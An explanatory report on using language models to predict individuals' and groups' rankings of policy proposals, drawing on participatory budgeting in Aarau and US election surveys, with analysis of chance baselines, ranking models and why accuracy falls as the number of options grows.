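# Ranking many policy options with language models, and why accuracy falls beyond two alternatives

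## What it means to rank policy options with a language model

Ranking policy options with a language model means giving the model a list of proposals and a description of the people concerned, then using its answers to predict how those people would rank the proposals. Researchers have tried this with presidential candidates, items from election programmes and small city projects.

In 2023, for example, the Swiss city of Aarau let the public decide how to spend CHF 50,000 on local projects. The city's final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), counts 161 submitted ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot after rejections, withdrawals and mergers. These included a public herb garden for CHF 800 and a water playground for CHF 25,000. Voting ran for two weeks in June, and 17 projects won. The city had hoped for 5,000 participants, but about 1,700 took part, 1,330 of them from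 Aarau. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) puts the number of eligible voters at 14,310.

Aarau used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. According to the World Resources Institute (WRI), the practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, when a newly elected Workers' Party government gave citizens a share of the city's spending decisions. Porto Alegre later suspended its programme, but the practice had already spread. A world atlas that PB Network describes lists over 11,000 cases, and Aziz and Shah (2020) report in *Participatory Budgeting* that Paris and Madrid each spend at least $100 million a year this way. One cycle of proposing, discussing and voting often takes a year.

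Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used Aarau's data to test whether a model could fill in the missing ballots of people who abstained. Nobody knows how the real abstainers would have voted, so the researchers selected voters whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, little trust in institutions or weak digital skills, removed their ballots, and had a model write replacements. They do not recommend replacing voters with software. Their models agreed with people far better in two-candidate US elections (84.5% on their measure) than on Aarau's 33 projects (5.7%).

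Such experiments draw on the wider idea of augmented democracy, in which software agents let citizens participate in more decisions than they have time for. In *Augmented Democracy*, the physicist César Hidalgo traces the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018, and he later gave a TED talk on it. Each person would have a "digital twin", a program that predicts how they would vote on a bill and that they can correct. Hidalgo proposed unofficial, non-binding trials. He argued that earlier experiments in direct democracy were limited by people's attention rather than by technology, citing Madrid, a city of millions where only a few citizen proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, distinguishes augmented democracy from the "AI politician", a single program that stands for office on everyone's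 behalf. One such candidate, in the Japanese city of Tama, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

### From a description of a person to a ballot

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a prompt for ranking policy options has three main parts. The persona describes the person whose choice the model is to predict. The menu is the set of options shown together. The ballot format specifies how the model must answer, such as by naming one favourite or scoring every option.

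In one published prompt, Majumdar and colleagues list five projects with their costs and the total budget, then ask which of them a 49-year-old man would prefer. He has a master's degree and no children, and is a Swiss citizen living in the Zelgli area of Aarau. Other versions of the persona include his political leanings, or how much he cares about sport, public space or projects for the elderly. These personal details came from a survey that the researchers had linked to the real votes. They ran the prompts 20 times at each of several low temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's wording is) and averaged the results.

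Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, addressed the model as if it were the voter. They had the votes of 180 university students on 24 possible projects in Zurich, along with the students' ratings of districts, project types and costs. A short program turned each student's ratings into sentences for the prompt. For a student from the Nord district who rated transport highly, the prompt included "You are a university student from Nord district" and a strong preference for transport. The model replied with project numbers, each preceded by a hash sign, and a second program extracted the numbers and counted them as a vote.

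Agreement between the models' ballots and the real ones depends on what the persona includes. It fell by 18.1% when Majumdar and colleagues left out people's stated project preferences, and by 3.5% when they left out political interests. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because someone who has said that sport matters and culture does not has already partly indicated how they would vote, whereas age and education allow only a guess based on what similar people tend to want. A city may be able to get such answers from people who do not vote. In Aarau, 3,592 people filled in the survey before the vote, more than twice as many as went on to vote.

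The methods described so far use prompting alone, with the model as its maker released it and no training on local votes. The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, in this case other people's recorded choices. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants in a Brazilian experiment with pairs of proposals, and tested them on the other half. Each training example contained a persona, two proposals and the person's choice, and appeared a second time with the proposals in reverse order. The training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original model frozen and adjusts a comparatively small set of additional parameters.

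Without that training, the same models always picked whichever proposal came first when Gudiño-Rosero ran them at temperature zero, so their output carried no information about the person. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and most were small, so the finding may not apply to current ones. Even at the time, Majumdar and colleagues got usable predictions for two-candidate elections from prompting alone. Gudiño-Rosero also tried adding a summary of the programme of each person's favoured candidate to GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt, but fine-tuning reproduced the group's preferences better, especially when the training sample was large.

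Fine-tuning requires existing votes on similar proposals. A city that wants to fill gaps in a vote under way can train on the ballots already cast, but a city that wants a forecast for a new list of proposals may have nothing to train on.

### Prediction and advice

Very similar prompts can serve three different purposes, and people who discuss "AI voting" often run them together.

A language model can be used to predict a single person's choice, which is tested against what that person chose. It can also be used to predict a group's ranking, which is tested against the ranking that follows from the group's real choices. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 residents prefer an outdoor cinema to a herb garden and 40 prefer the garden. A model predicts "cinema" for 60 people, but 30 of them prefer the garden. It gets only 40 of the 100 residents right,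 which is worse than tossing a coin, yet its total of 60 to 40 is exactly correct. A second model that predicts "cinema" for everybody gets 60 residents right but wrongly shows the group as unanimous.

The remaining purpose is advice, which means asking the model which policy is best. Ballots cannot show whether the answer is right, because it depends on evidence about what the policy would do and on a view of what matters. A model might recommend the garden to a committed cinema supporter for excellent reasons, but the answer would be wrong as a prediction of that person's vote. This report covers prediction, for individuals and for groups. Advice needs a different standard of success, and good scores on prediction are not evidence of good advice.

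It is easy to cross this line by accident. In Yang and colleagues' prompt template, the persona was optional. Without it, the prompt described the voter only as a university student in Zurich and asked for votes based on personal interest. A ballot produced that way reflects the model's general picture of such a student, not the wishes of any particular student.

Something similar can happen even when the model is given a persona. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where software agents write opinions and rank statements on behalf of absent users. The agents are designed to add no views of their own. Yet the opinions they wrote from stored notes about their users resembled one another more (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began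 with the same phrase. Low and colleagues take this as a hint that the model's default view influenced the opinions, though they had only 33 interview-based opinions to compare. A ranking submitted on a citizen's behalf may therefore partly reflect the model's view.

### One voter, three proposals, five kinds of ballot

Three proposals from the Aarau ballot are enough to define the remaining terms: summer cinema nights at the open-air pool (CHF 10,000), public bicycle pumps (CHF 4,000) and the public herb garden (CHF 800). A hypothetical resident likes the cinema best, the pumps next and the garden least.

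A pairwise choice is between two options, such as a cinema or pumps. Three options make three pairs. A full ranking puts every option in order. Common ballot formats differ in how many of the pairs they put in order.

| Ballot format | What the voter does | This resident's ballot | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Names one option | Cinema | Cinema over pumps, cinema over garden |
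| Approval | Marks every option worth supporting | Cinema, pumps | Cinema over garden, pumps over garden |
| Scores | Rates each option, here from 1 to 5 | Cinema 5, pumps 4, garden 2 | All three |
| Points | Divides a fixed total, here 10 | Cinema 6, pumps 3, garden 1 | All three |
| Full ranking | Orders all the options | Cinema, pumps, garden | All three |

The single-choice ballot doesn't show whether the voter prefers the pumps or the garden, and the approval ballot doesn't show whether they prefer the cinema or the pumps. A full ranking orders every pair but, as Pournaras points out, doesn't show how much more the voter wants one option than another. Points do show this, and they also let members of a minority give most of their points to the one project that matters to them. Aarau used a points ballot, known as cumulative voting, and required each voter to spread their 10 points over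 at least three projects so that nobody could put everything on one.

Many "ranked" ballots are only partial rankings. On the ballot Yang and colleagues used, voters chose and ranked five of 24 projects, which left the other 19 unordered among themselves.

### Orders and cycles

Suppose the resident answers the three pairwise questions separately and prefers the cinema to the pumps, the pumps to the garden, and the cinema to the garden. These answers fit into one ranking and are transitive, which means that whenever the resident prefers A to B and B to C, the resident also prefers A to C.

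If the last answer were garden over cinema instead, the resident would prefer the cinema to the pumps, the pumps to the garden and the garden to the cinema. This is a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three answers, because whichever proposal is ranked first loses to one below it. Three questions with two possible answers each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of answers. Six correspond to the six possible rankings and two are cycles, so a respondent who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

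Cycles can arise only when someone asks about each pair separately. A ballot of scores, points or ranks cannot contain one, because numbers and positions are already in order. Majumdar and colleagues use "transitivity" to mean agreement between the ballots that the same voter or model gives in two formats, so their transitivity figures don't measure cycles.

### How the task grows with the menu

Each of *n* options can be paired with *n* − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A full ranking has *n* candidates for first place, *n* − 1 for second, and so on down to one for last. Multiplying these numbers gives *n*!, the number of possible orderings.

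| Options on the menu | Pairs | Possible orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 |
| 24 | 276 | about 6.2 × 10²³ |
| 33 | 528 | about 8.7 × 10³⁶ |

A pairwise choice, a single-choice ballot and a full ranking are equivalent when there are two options, but they differ when there are three or more. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. A computer can easily handle 528 short pairwise questions, though that is too many for even a patient resident. The number of possible orderings grows so much faster that nobody could list them all for Aarau's ballot, let alone ask a model to compare them.

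Transitivity makes long rankings feasible for people. If a voter's answers never form a cycle, we can rank 33 projects without asking about all 528 pairs. We add one project at a time, comparing it first with the project in the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear. This takes at most 135 questions. If the answers do contain cycles, this method still produces a ranking, but the result may depend on the order in which we add the projects.

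Real ballots contain much less information than a full ranking. An Aarau voter who gave 6, 3 and 1 points to three projects ranked those three in order and above the 30 others, which determines the order of 93 of the 528 pairs. The other 435 pairs are ties between projects that received no points.

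## Setting up a fair test when the number of options changes

Raw accuracy scores from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable, because random guessing is right less often when there are more options. A model that correctly names the favourite proposal of half the people in a test does no better than chance if there are two proposals, but much better than chance if there are 33, since random picks would then be right only about 3% of the time. A falling score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is worse at handling long lists.

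The chance baseline for top-choice accuracy is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options. A common correction rescales the score so that random answers get 0 and perfect answers get 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that picks the favourite from two options 60% of the time has a chance-corrected score of (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A model that picks the favourite from five options 40% of the time has a score of (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. The five-option result is further above chance, although its raw accuracy is lower.

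Some other measures have surprisingly high baselines. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict the same person's answers in 19 new studies. Their accuracy measure gave partial credit for near misses on a scale. The model scored 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629, so the model's score corrected for chance is only 0.32.

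When voters approve projects or distribute points, the easiest way to find the baseline is to generate random valid ballots and score them the same way as the model's ballots. Majumdar and colleagues' human-AI consistency measure needs a baseline found this way because it counts matching pairs. An Aarau voter who supports three projects leaves most pairs tied, so the baseline is not necessarily 1/2 or 1/33.

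### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is the standard measure of agreement between two rankings. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings get 1, reversed rankings get −1, and random rankings average 0 however many options there are. If a resident ranks the cinema first, the pumps second and the garden third, and a model predicts cinema, garden, pumps, the two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

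When there are no ties, every pair is in either the same order or the opposite order, so a pairwise accuracy of *p* gives tau = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. The best model in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) predicted 76.7% of choices between two Brazilian policy proposals, which gives a tau of 0.53. The chance correction for two options gives the same number, (0.767 − 0.50)/0.50. Tau therefore adds no evidence when a study already reports pairwise accuracy.

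Tau has an advantage when the number of options grows, because it stays the same if the model's accuracy on pairs stays the same. But it needs a full ranking from each person, and it counts a mistake between the 31st and 32nd proposals as heavily as one between the top two. A city that wants to know what people would put first still needs to measure top-choice accuracy.

### Why top-choice accuracy falls even if skill does not

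To name someone's favourite option, a language model has to rank it above every other option, so each added option is another chance for error. How fast accuracy falls depends on how the errors are related, and two simple models of that relationship predict very different rates.

The Bradley–Terry model describes choices between two options. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For example, an option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 with probability 3/4. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) write each strength as the exponential of a score, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

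Plackett–Luce extends this to menus. The probability that an option comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the menu. A full ranking comes from drawing the winner this way, removing it, and repeating the draw among the remaining options. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, state the model as a contest between two sets of options, where each set's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Here one set contains only the true favourite and the other contains all its rivals.

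Suppose that, in the model's predictions, a person's true favourite beats each rival 76.7% of the time. Its odds against each rival are then 0.767/0.233, or 3.29 to 1. If every rival has strength 1, the favourite has strength 3.29, and Plackett–Luce gives a top-choice accuracy of 3.29/(3.29 + *n* − 1) with *n* options.

The other simple model treats the comparisons with different rivals as independent, so losing to one rival makes losing to another no more likely. The favourite then beats all *n* − 1 rivals with probability 0.767^(*n* − 1).

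| Options | Chance | Plackett–Luce | Plackett–Luce, corrected for chance | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77% | 0.53 | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% | 0.43 | 59% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 0.31 | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 0.19 | 9% |
| 33 | 3% | 9% | 0.06 | about 0.02% |

Skill at comparing two options is the same in every row, so accuracy could fall from 77% with two options to 45% with five simply because there are more options, not because the model compares them less well. Correcting for chance doesn't remove the fall, since it only accounts for lucky guesses.

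With ten or more options, the figures that assume independent errors are below chance. This is because they give the probability that the favourite wins all its comparisons, and independent errors often leave no option that beats every other. A model that had to name a favourite in those cases would still sometimes be right.

### Why real answers may follow neither model

The Plackett–Luce model implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their usual counterexample, travellers split evenly between a car and a red bus. Adding an otherwise identical blue bus should leave the car with about half of the travellers, but the model gives each vehicle a third. Two nearly identical cycling proposals on a city's ballot would cause the same problem.

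Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each label on a list. They took texts for which Jev gave substantial probability to both the correct label and a wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Under Luce's rule, the correct label's probability should have fallen from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase's probability came mostly from the original wrong label.

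People's choices can break the rule too. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) looks at how San Franciscans chose among six ways of commuting. It reports that the multinomial logit model, which has the same form as Plackett–Luce, predicted their choices much worse than a model that lets some options be closer substitutes than others.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because they share causes. If a persona omits a resident's love of film, the model will probably underrate the cinema against every other option. The model therefore picks the resident's favourite from a long list more often than it would if the errors were independent.

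Average pairwise accuracy alone isn't enough to derive the expected accuracy on a long menu, which also depends on how pairwise accuracy varies across people. As an extreme example, suppose a model predicts half the population perfectly and gets 53.4% of pairs right for the other half, for an average of 76.7%. With 33 options, it would identify every favourite in the first half and, under Plackett–Luce, about 3% in the second. Its overall accuracy would be 52%, compared with 9% if it got 76.7% of pairs right for everyone.

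Published data from a different task can be used to check both models. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested Laya, a small neural network that reads a text and chooses among written labels. On a pool of 24 labels for customer-support tickets and personnel requests, the fine-tuned version preferred the correct label to a single rival about 97.5% of the time. From that figure, Plackett–Luce with equal rivals predicts 63% accuracy on the full list, and the independent-errors model predicts 56%. The measured accuracy was 80%.

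Differences in the strength of rivals probably explain part of this gap. Khan and colleagues found that the strength of the strongest rival predicted Laya's errors better than the number of rivals that could beat the correct label. Adding a proposal that a resident would never consider may have almost no effect on accuracy, while adding a close competitor to the favourite may reduce it a lot.

Their data fitted a compromise formula that divides the two-option odds by (*n* − 1)^*c* when there are *n* options. Plackett–Luce with equal rivals is the case *c* = 1, and their estimates ran from 0.68 to 0.88. Starting from 76.7%, a *c* of 0.75 would give 54% with five options and 20% with 33. These figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the assumption. On a mixed pool of 35 labels, the same rule predicted 64% for the fine-tuned model, which scored 54%.

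### A test that changes only the menu

Many comparisons of short and long lists of options change several things at once. Khan and colleagues cite MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that raised the number of answers per question from four to ten but also made the questions harder. Majumdar and colleagues compared US presidential elections with projects in Aarau, so the voters, the subject and, in part, the ballot format changed along with the number of options.

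A fair test keeps the people and the list of proposals the same and uses nested menus, where each longer menu contains all the shorter ones. For each person, the tester starts with that person's favourite and one rival drawn at random from the list, then adds more random rivals to make menus of three, five, ten, 20 and 33 proposals. The correct answer is the same on every menu, so a wrong answer on a longer menu cannot come from a change of target. Khan and colleagues built their questions this way, with up to 35 labels and up to ten random draws per text.

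The choice of rivals affects accuracy. Rajput and colleagues put the correct label and its strongest rival on every list, then lengthened the lists to as many as 255 labels. Adding labels from the same subject hardly changed accuracy up to 64 options (85.3% with two, 85.9% with 64), presumably because the strongest rival was there from the start. Adding unrelated labels reduced it to 81.4% at 255. To measure how accuracy changes as a real ballot grows, a policy test should therefore draw rivals at random from that ballot, rather than add irrelevant proposals or always start with the closest competitor.

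The options need to be reshuffled for each person and menu. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that on very long lists, two models, HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0, chose mostly from the first 20 options, while Gemini models spread their answers almost evenly. Without shuffling, a model that favours early options would look skilful whenever popular proposals happened to come early.

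The ballot format should be the same for any number of options, and single choice is the simplest. The persona, instructions, model version and temperature should also stay fixed. If a tester asks the model to pick one favourite from a pair but to distribute ten points over 33 projects, any difference in the scores could come from the format.

A tester can also estimate how much of the fall in accuracy comes from having more opportunities for error, without assuming Plackett–Luce or independent errors. The tester asks the model to compare the favourite with each rival separately, then counts how often the favourite wins every comparison on a given menu. If the model picks the favourite about as often when it sees the whole menu, the extra opportunities for error account for most of the fall. If it picks the favourite much less often, the long list itself is lowering accuracy.

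Khan and colleagues made this comparison and found that the two figures differed by at most 4.7 percentage points on the longest lists in three of their pools, with the whole-menu answers usually more accurate. Most of Laya's fall in accuracy therefore followed arithmetically from the larger number of options. This may not hold for policy prediction, because Laya is a small classifier and its task was to find a correct label in synthetic text, with no persona or human preference to predict.

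Unlike the label on a text, a resident's favourite may depend on which other options are offered, as with the two cycling proposals. If the tester collects one full ranking from each resident and derives every favourite from it, the answers are always consistent, which hides any such effect. If residents choose separately from each set of options, the effect shows up, but the task takes longer and they may remember earlier answers. A reasonable compromise is to collect rankings from everyone and separate choices from a smaller group.

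The test also needs enough people. With 300 participants and a true accuracy of 9%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, which is large compared with a chance baseline of 3%. Asking the model about the same person in ten different orders reduces the noise from ordering but doesn't add participants, so Khan and colleagues calculated their margins from the number of texts rather than the number of draws.

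No published study appears to have used this nested design with policy proposals. The Brazilian experiment came close, because its participants saw sets of either two or five proposals from the same list of 67. Gudiño and colleagues analysed only the pairs, citing evidence that models perform poorly with three or more options, and Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis also uses pairs. The five-proposal answers could support a partial test, but two set sizes are too few to show the shape of the accuracy curve.

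### Guesses the model has to beat

A model can score above chance without using any information about individuals. If 20% of residents favour the same one of 33 proposals, predicting that proposal for everyone gives 20% accuracy, more than six times chance. Every test should therefore include this guess as a baseline, using the most popular proposal among people outside the test group.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) make an unusually complete set of comparisons in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. In the 2026 revision, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

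| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Claude with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model fine-tuned on the same material | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude with demographics was 25 points above chance but only one point above the popularity guess, so almost all its apparent success came from predicting the answers Americans commonly give. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that a model with no information about the person scored 0.734 on their measure, and that adding the full set of more than 500 answers raised the score by only 0.014.

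Another simple guess in politics is that people follow their party, which Gudiño and colleagues call the bundle rule. It predicts that a left-wing Brazilian will choose a proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative one from Bolsonaro's. The rule can't choose between two proposals from the same programme. With more options, it will often leave several proposals, so the tester has to pick one of them at random or take the most popular.

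The decision trees in Park and colleagues' table are conventional statistical models, which learn from other people's answers to the question they have to predict. They did about as well as Claude did with interview and survey answers combined. In Majumdar and colleagues' experiments, a neural network trained on voters' traits was 1.7% more consistent with individual ballots than the language models were. A language model may still be the better choice for proposals nobody has voted on, since a conventional model would have no answers to learn from.

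### How well people repeat their own choices

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, which limits how well any model can predict them. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, usually with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) found that people who compared the same two political profiles twice, moments apart, made the same choice about 75% of the time.

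The highest accuracy a model could reach may be above the 77% agreement rate. Clayton and colleagues assume that a recorded answer matches a person's real preference except for an occasional swap. If every answer has a 13% chance of being swapped, two answers agree when both are right or both are swapped, which happens 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time. A model that predicted every real preference correctly would match 87% of the recorded answers.

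If the instability comes from only some people instead, the limit is lower. Suppose 46% of people toss a coin each time and the rest never change their minds. Agreement is again 77%, but no model could do better than that. The same repeat test is therefore compatible with a limit anywhere between 77% and 87%, so a model can predict people's answers slightly better than they repeat them.

Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own agreement, which can make the model look better than it is. In Park and colleagues' data, Claude reaches 92% of human agreement when given interviews and surveys, but predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and human agreement the model closes. Claude closes 67% of the gap with interviews and surveys, and 5% with demographics alone.

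Repeatability also varies with the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), most participants gave the same answer to repeated moral dilemmas more than 90% of the time, but on the controversial ones individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%. A city therefore needs to repeat some of its own menus rather than use a figure from another survey. It needs to do this at each menu size, because a resident who reliably prefers the cinema to the garden may choose less consistently when 31 other projects are also available.

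The reliability figure also has to come from individuals, because groups can agree closely even when many of their members change their minds. Gudiño and colleagues report a test-retest reliability of 95% for their Brazilian data, but they estimated it by comparing the overall preferences of separate groups of participants.

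## What happened when the options went from two to five to thirty-three

Majumdar and colleagues compared language models' ballots with real people's. Average human-AI consistency was 84.5% with two options, 28.0% with five and 5.7% with 33. Few studies of real political choices cover such a range, so these figures are the main evidence that models do worse with more options. They are hard to interpret, however, because random ballots also score lower when there are more options, and because the votes differed in much more than the number of options.

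### Three votes and six models

Majumdar and colleagues first released the study in June 2024, with results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The final version, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, covers six models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek R1. The researchers ran their prompts between June and November 2023 and between April and August 2025. DeepSeek R1, the newest of the six, came out in January 2025, and several of the others were small or cheap models even when they were new.

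The final version counts 363 elections, but each is a combination of a vote, a model, a ballot format, a type of persona and a counting rule. The human ballots come from only five votes, three in the United States and two in Aarau.

The US ballots come from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each persona listed the respondent's race, gender, age, state, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and feelings about the American flag. The prompt then asked which of the two main candidates the person would prefer, such as Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012.

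The five-option menu was part of the survey that Aarau's residents received before the real vote. It had a budget of CHF 50,000 and offered five hypothetical projects, which were litter bins in the woods (CHF 5,000), activities for elderly people (CHF 10,000), counselling at a school (CHF 15,000), a refurbished park (CHF 30,000) and better bike lanes (CHF 40,000). Respondents voted on them three times, first naming a favourite, then approving any number and finally giving scores.

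The 33-option menu was Aarau's actual ballot. Of the 1,703 people who voted, 505 had also completed the survey, so the researchers could write personas for them.

| | US elections | Aarau survey | Aarau vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 | 5 | 33 |
| People | about 17,010 | 3,314 | 505 |
| Ballot formats | Single choice | Single choice, approval, scores | Points, with single choice and approval derived from them |
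| Language models | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Human-AI consistency | 84.5% | 28.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o mini did best of the language models on both Aarau menus. On the longer one, Majumdar and colleagues report that it led GPT-3.5 by 4.7% and Llama 3 8B by 10.2%. Their conventional neural network was barely ahead of the language models, so the low scores in Aarau are not limited to language models. Either the survey answers are of little use for predicting which of 33 projects a person will support, or 505 voters are too few to learn the pattern from.

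In all three US elections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini put the same candidate ahead as the survey respondents did, but their margins were off by about 4 to 12 points. In 2012, the leading candidate was ahead by 18 points among respondents, 30 on GPT-3.5's ballots and 26 on GPT-4o mini's. In 2020, the lead was 16 points among respondents and 5 on GPT-4o mini's ballots.

Leaving people's project preferences out of the persona lowered the score by 18.1%. This can't mean percentage points on the 33-project ballot, where the score was only 5.7%. If the loss is relative, that score would fall to about 4.7%. The traits also helped unevenly. The models were more accurate than average for supporters of environmental and public-space projects, and less accurate for people who cared about projects for the elderly.

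### What random ballots would score

To calculate consistency, Majumdar and colleagues turn each ballot into a table of pairwise preferences. If a resident approves one project and not another, the table records a 1 for the approved project over the other. With points or scores, the project with the higher number gets the 1. Ties don't count. They then check which 1s in the resident's table also appear in the model's.

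Suppose a resident approves the cinema and the bicycle pumps but not the herb garden. The resident's ballot implies two preferences, cinema over garden and pumps over garden. If the model approves only the cinema, its ballot implies cinema over pumps and cinema over garden. The model has reproduced one of the resident's two preferences, so it would score 50%.

On this reading of the measure, the chance baseline is easy to work out. Take any pair that the person put in order, with X above Y. A random ballot that approves *a* of *m* options reproduces this preference only if it includes X and leaves out Y. The probability that it includes X is *a*/*m*, and the probability that it then leaves out Y is (*m* − *a*)/(*m* − 1). The expected score is therefore

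*a*(*m* − *a*) / (*m*(*m* − 1))

The result depends on how many options the random ballot approves, but not on how many the person approved.

| Options | Approved on the random ballot | Expected score | Reported average for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 30% | 28.0% |
| 33 | 1 | 3% | 5.7% |
| 33 | 3 | 9% | 5.7% |
| 33 | 5 | 13% | 5.7% |

The models clearly beat chance in the US elections, with a chance-corrected score of 0.69. On the two Aarau menus, they may have done no better than random ballots. Random score ballots have a higher chance baseline than the table shows for five options, because X scores above Y 40% of the time when each project gets a random score from 1 to 5.

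This conclusion is conditional, because Majumdar and colleagues don't state what they divide the number of matches by. The description of their published code doesn't settle this, because it lists only one consistency script, for the US elections. That script calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of options that appear on both ballots divided by the number that appear on either. The plausible formulas all give the same answer with two candidates but differ greatly with 33 projects, as the following calculation for ballots that each approve three projects shows.

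| Possible definition of the score | Random ballot | Perfect prediction | What 5.7% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's ordered pairs that the model reproduces | 8.5% | 100% | Slightly worse than chance |
| Jaccard similarity of the chosen projects | 5.6% | 100% | Equal to chance |
| Matching pairs as a share of all 528 pairs | 1.5% | 17% | Well above chance |
| Share of matches among pairs that both ballots order | 50% | 100% | Far worse than chance |

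We can rule out the last definition, since it would mean that the models almost always reversed people's preferences. The paper's wording best fits the share of the person's ordered pairs, because it treats the human ballot as the reference. The 2024 version used Jaccard similarity and reported nearly the same averages (82.3%, 27.2% and 4.5%), although for a different set of models. On that measure too, random ballots would score 20% to 30% in the five-project survey if both ballots named one or two projects. But if the final version divided by all 528 pairs, a score of 5.7% would be about a third of the maximum for three-project ballots, which would mean the models had learned something about Aarau's voters.

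The length of the models' ballots can also affect the score. With full personas and project descriptions, the models chose on average three more of the 33 projects than they did with less information. If the score is the share of the person's pairs that a ballot reproduces, lengthening a random ballot from three projects to six raises its expected score from 9% to 15%. Some of the apparent benefit of a richer prompt could therefore come from longer ballots rather than better predictions. Scoring random ballots of the same lengths as the models' would separate these two effects and show whether 5.7% is above chance.

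Majumdar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Kemeny distance, which counts the pairs of options that two ballots rank in opposite order, and found similar trends. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one formula, but a distance also needs a chance baseline before anyone can compare it across menus.

### What else changed besides the menu

Even with a known baseline, comparing the three votes would not isolate the effect of the number of options. The US personas included the person's party and ideology, which nearly reveal the vote when the only choices are a Democrat and a Republican. In the 2024 version of the study, political belief was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a US voter. In Aarau the relationship was reversed, and political belief helped to explain mismatches. Knowing that someone leans left is little help in predicting whether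 they want a boules court or a children's disco.

The models also had more background knowledge about the US elections. Journalists and political scientists had analysed all three elections in detail, including how each demographic group voted, before GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 were trained. The models had no comparable analysis to learn from for the Aarau projects, most of which were new ideas from residents.

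The two Aarau menus make a closer comparison, since they share a city, a subject and a source of personas. But survey respondents made a hypothetical choice among broad types of project, while voters decided what the city would pay for, from a list that included many small, specific proposals. The survey offered one project for elderly people, while the real ballot offered several, including a gathering for over-70s and an intergenerational project. All 505 people in the real vote had also chosen to take part, whereas many of the survey respondents later did not vote.

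The ballot instructions changed as well. Survey respondents could name one favourite, but the points ballot forced voters who felt strongly about only one project to support two others. Choices made to satisfy a rule are probably harder to predict than strong preferences, however many options there are.

### The same voter on different ballots

Majumdar and colleagues also checked whether a voter expresses the same preferences in different ballot formats. On the paper's measure, people were consistent 97.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 74.3% for GPT-4o mini, 72.1% for GPT-3.5, 71.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.7% for DeepSeek R1.

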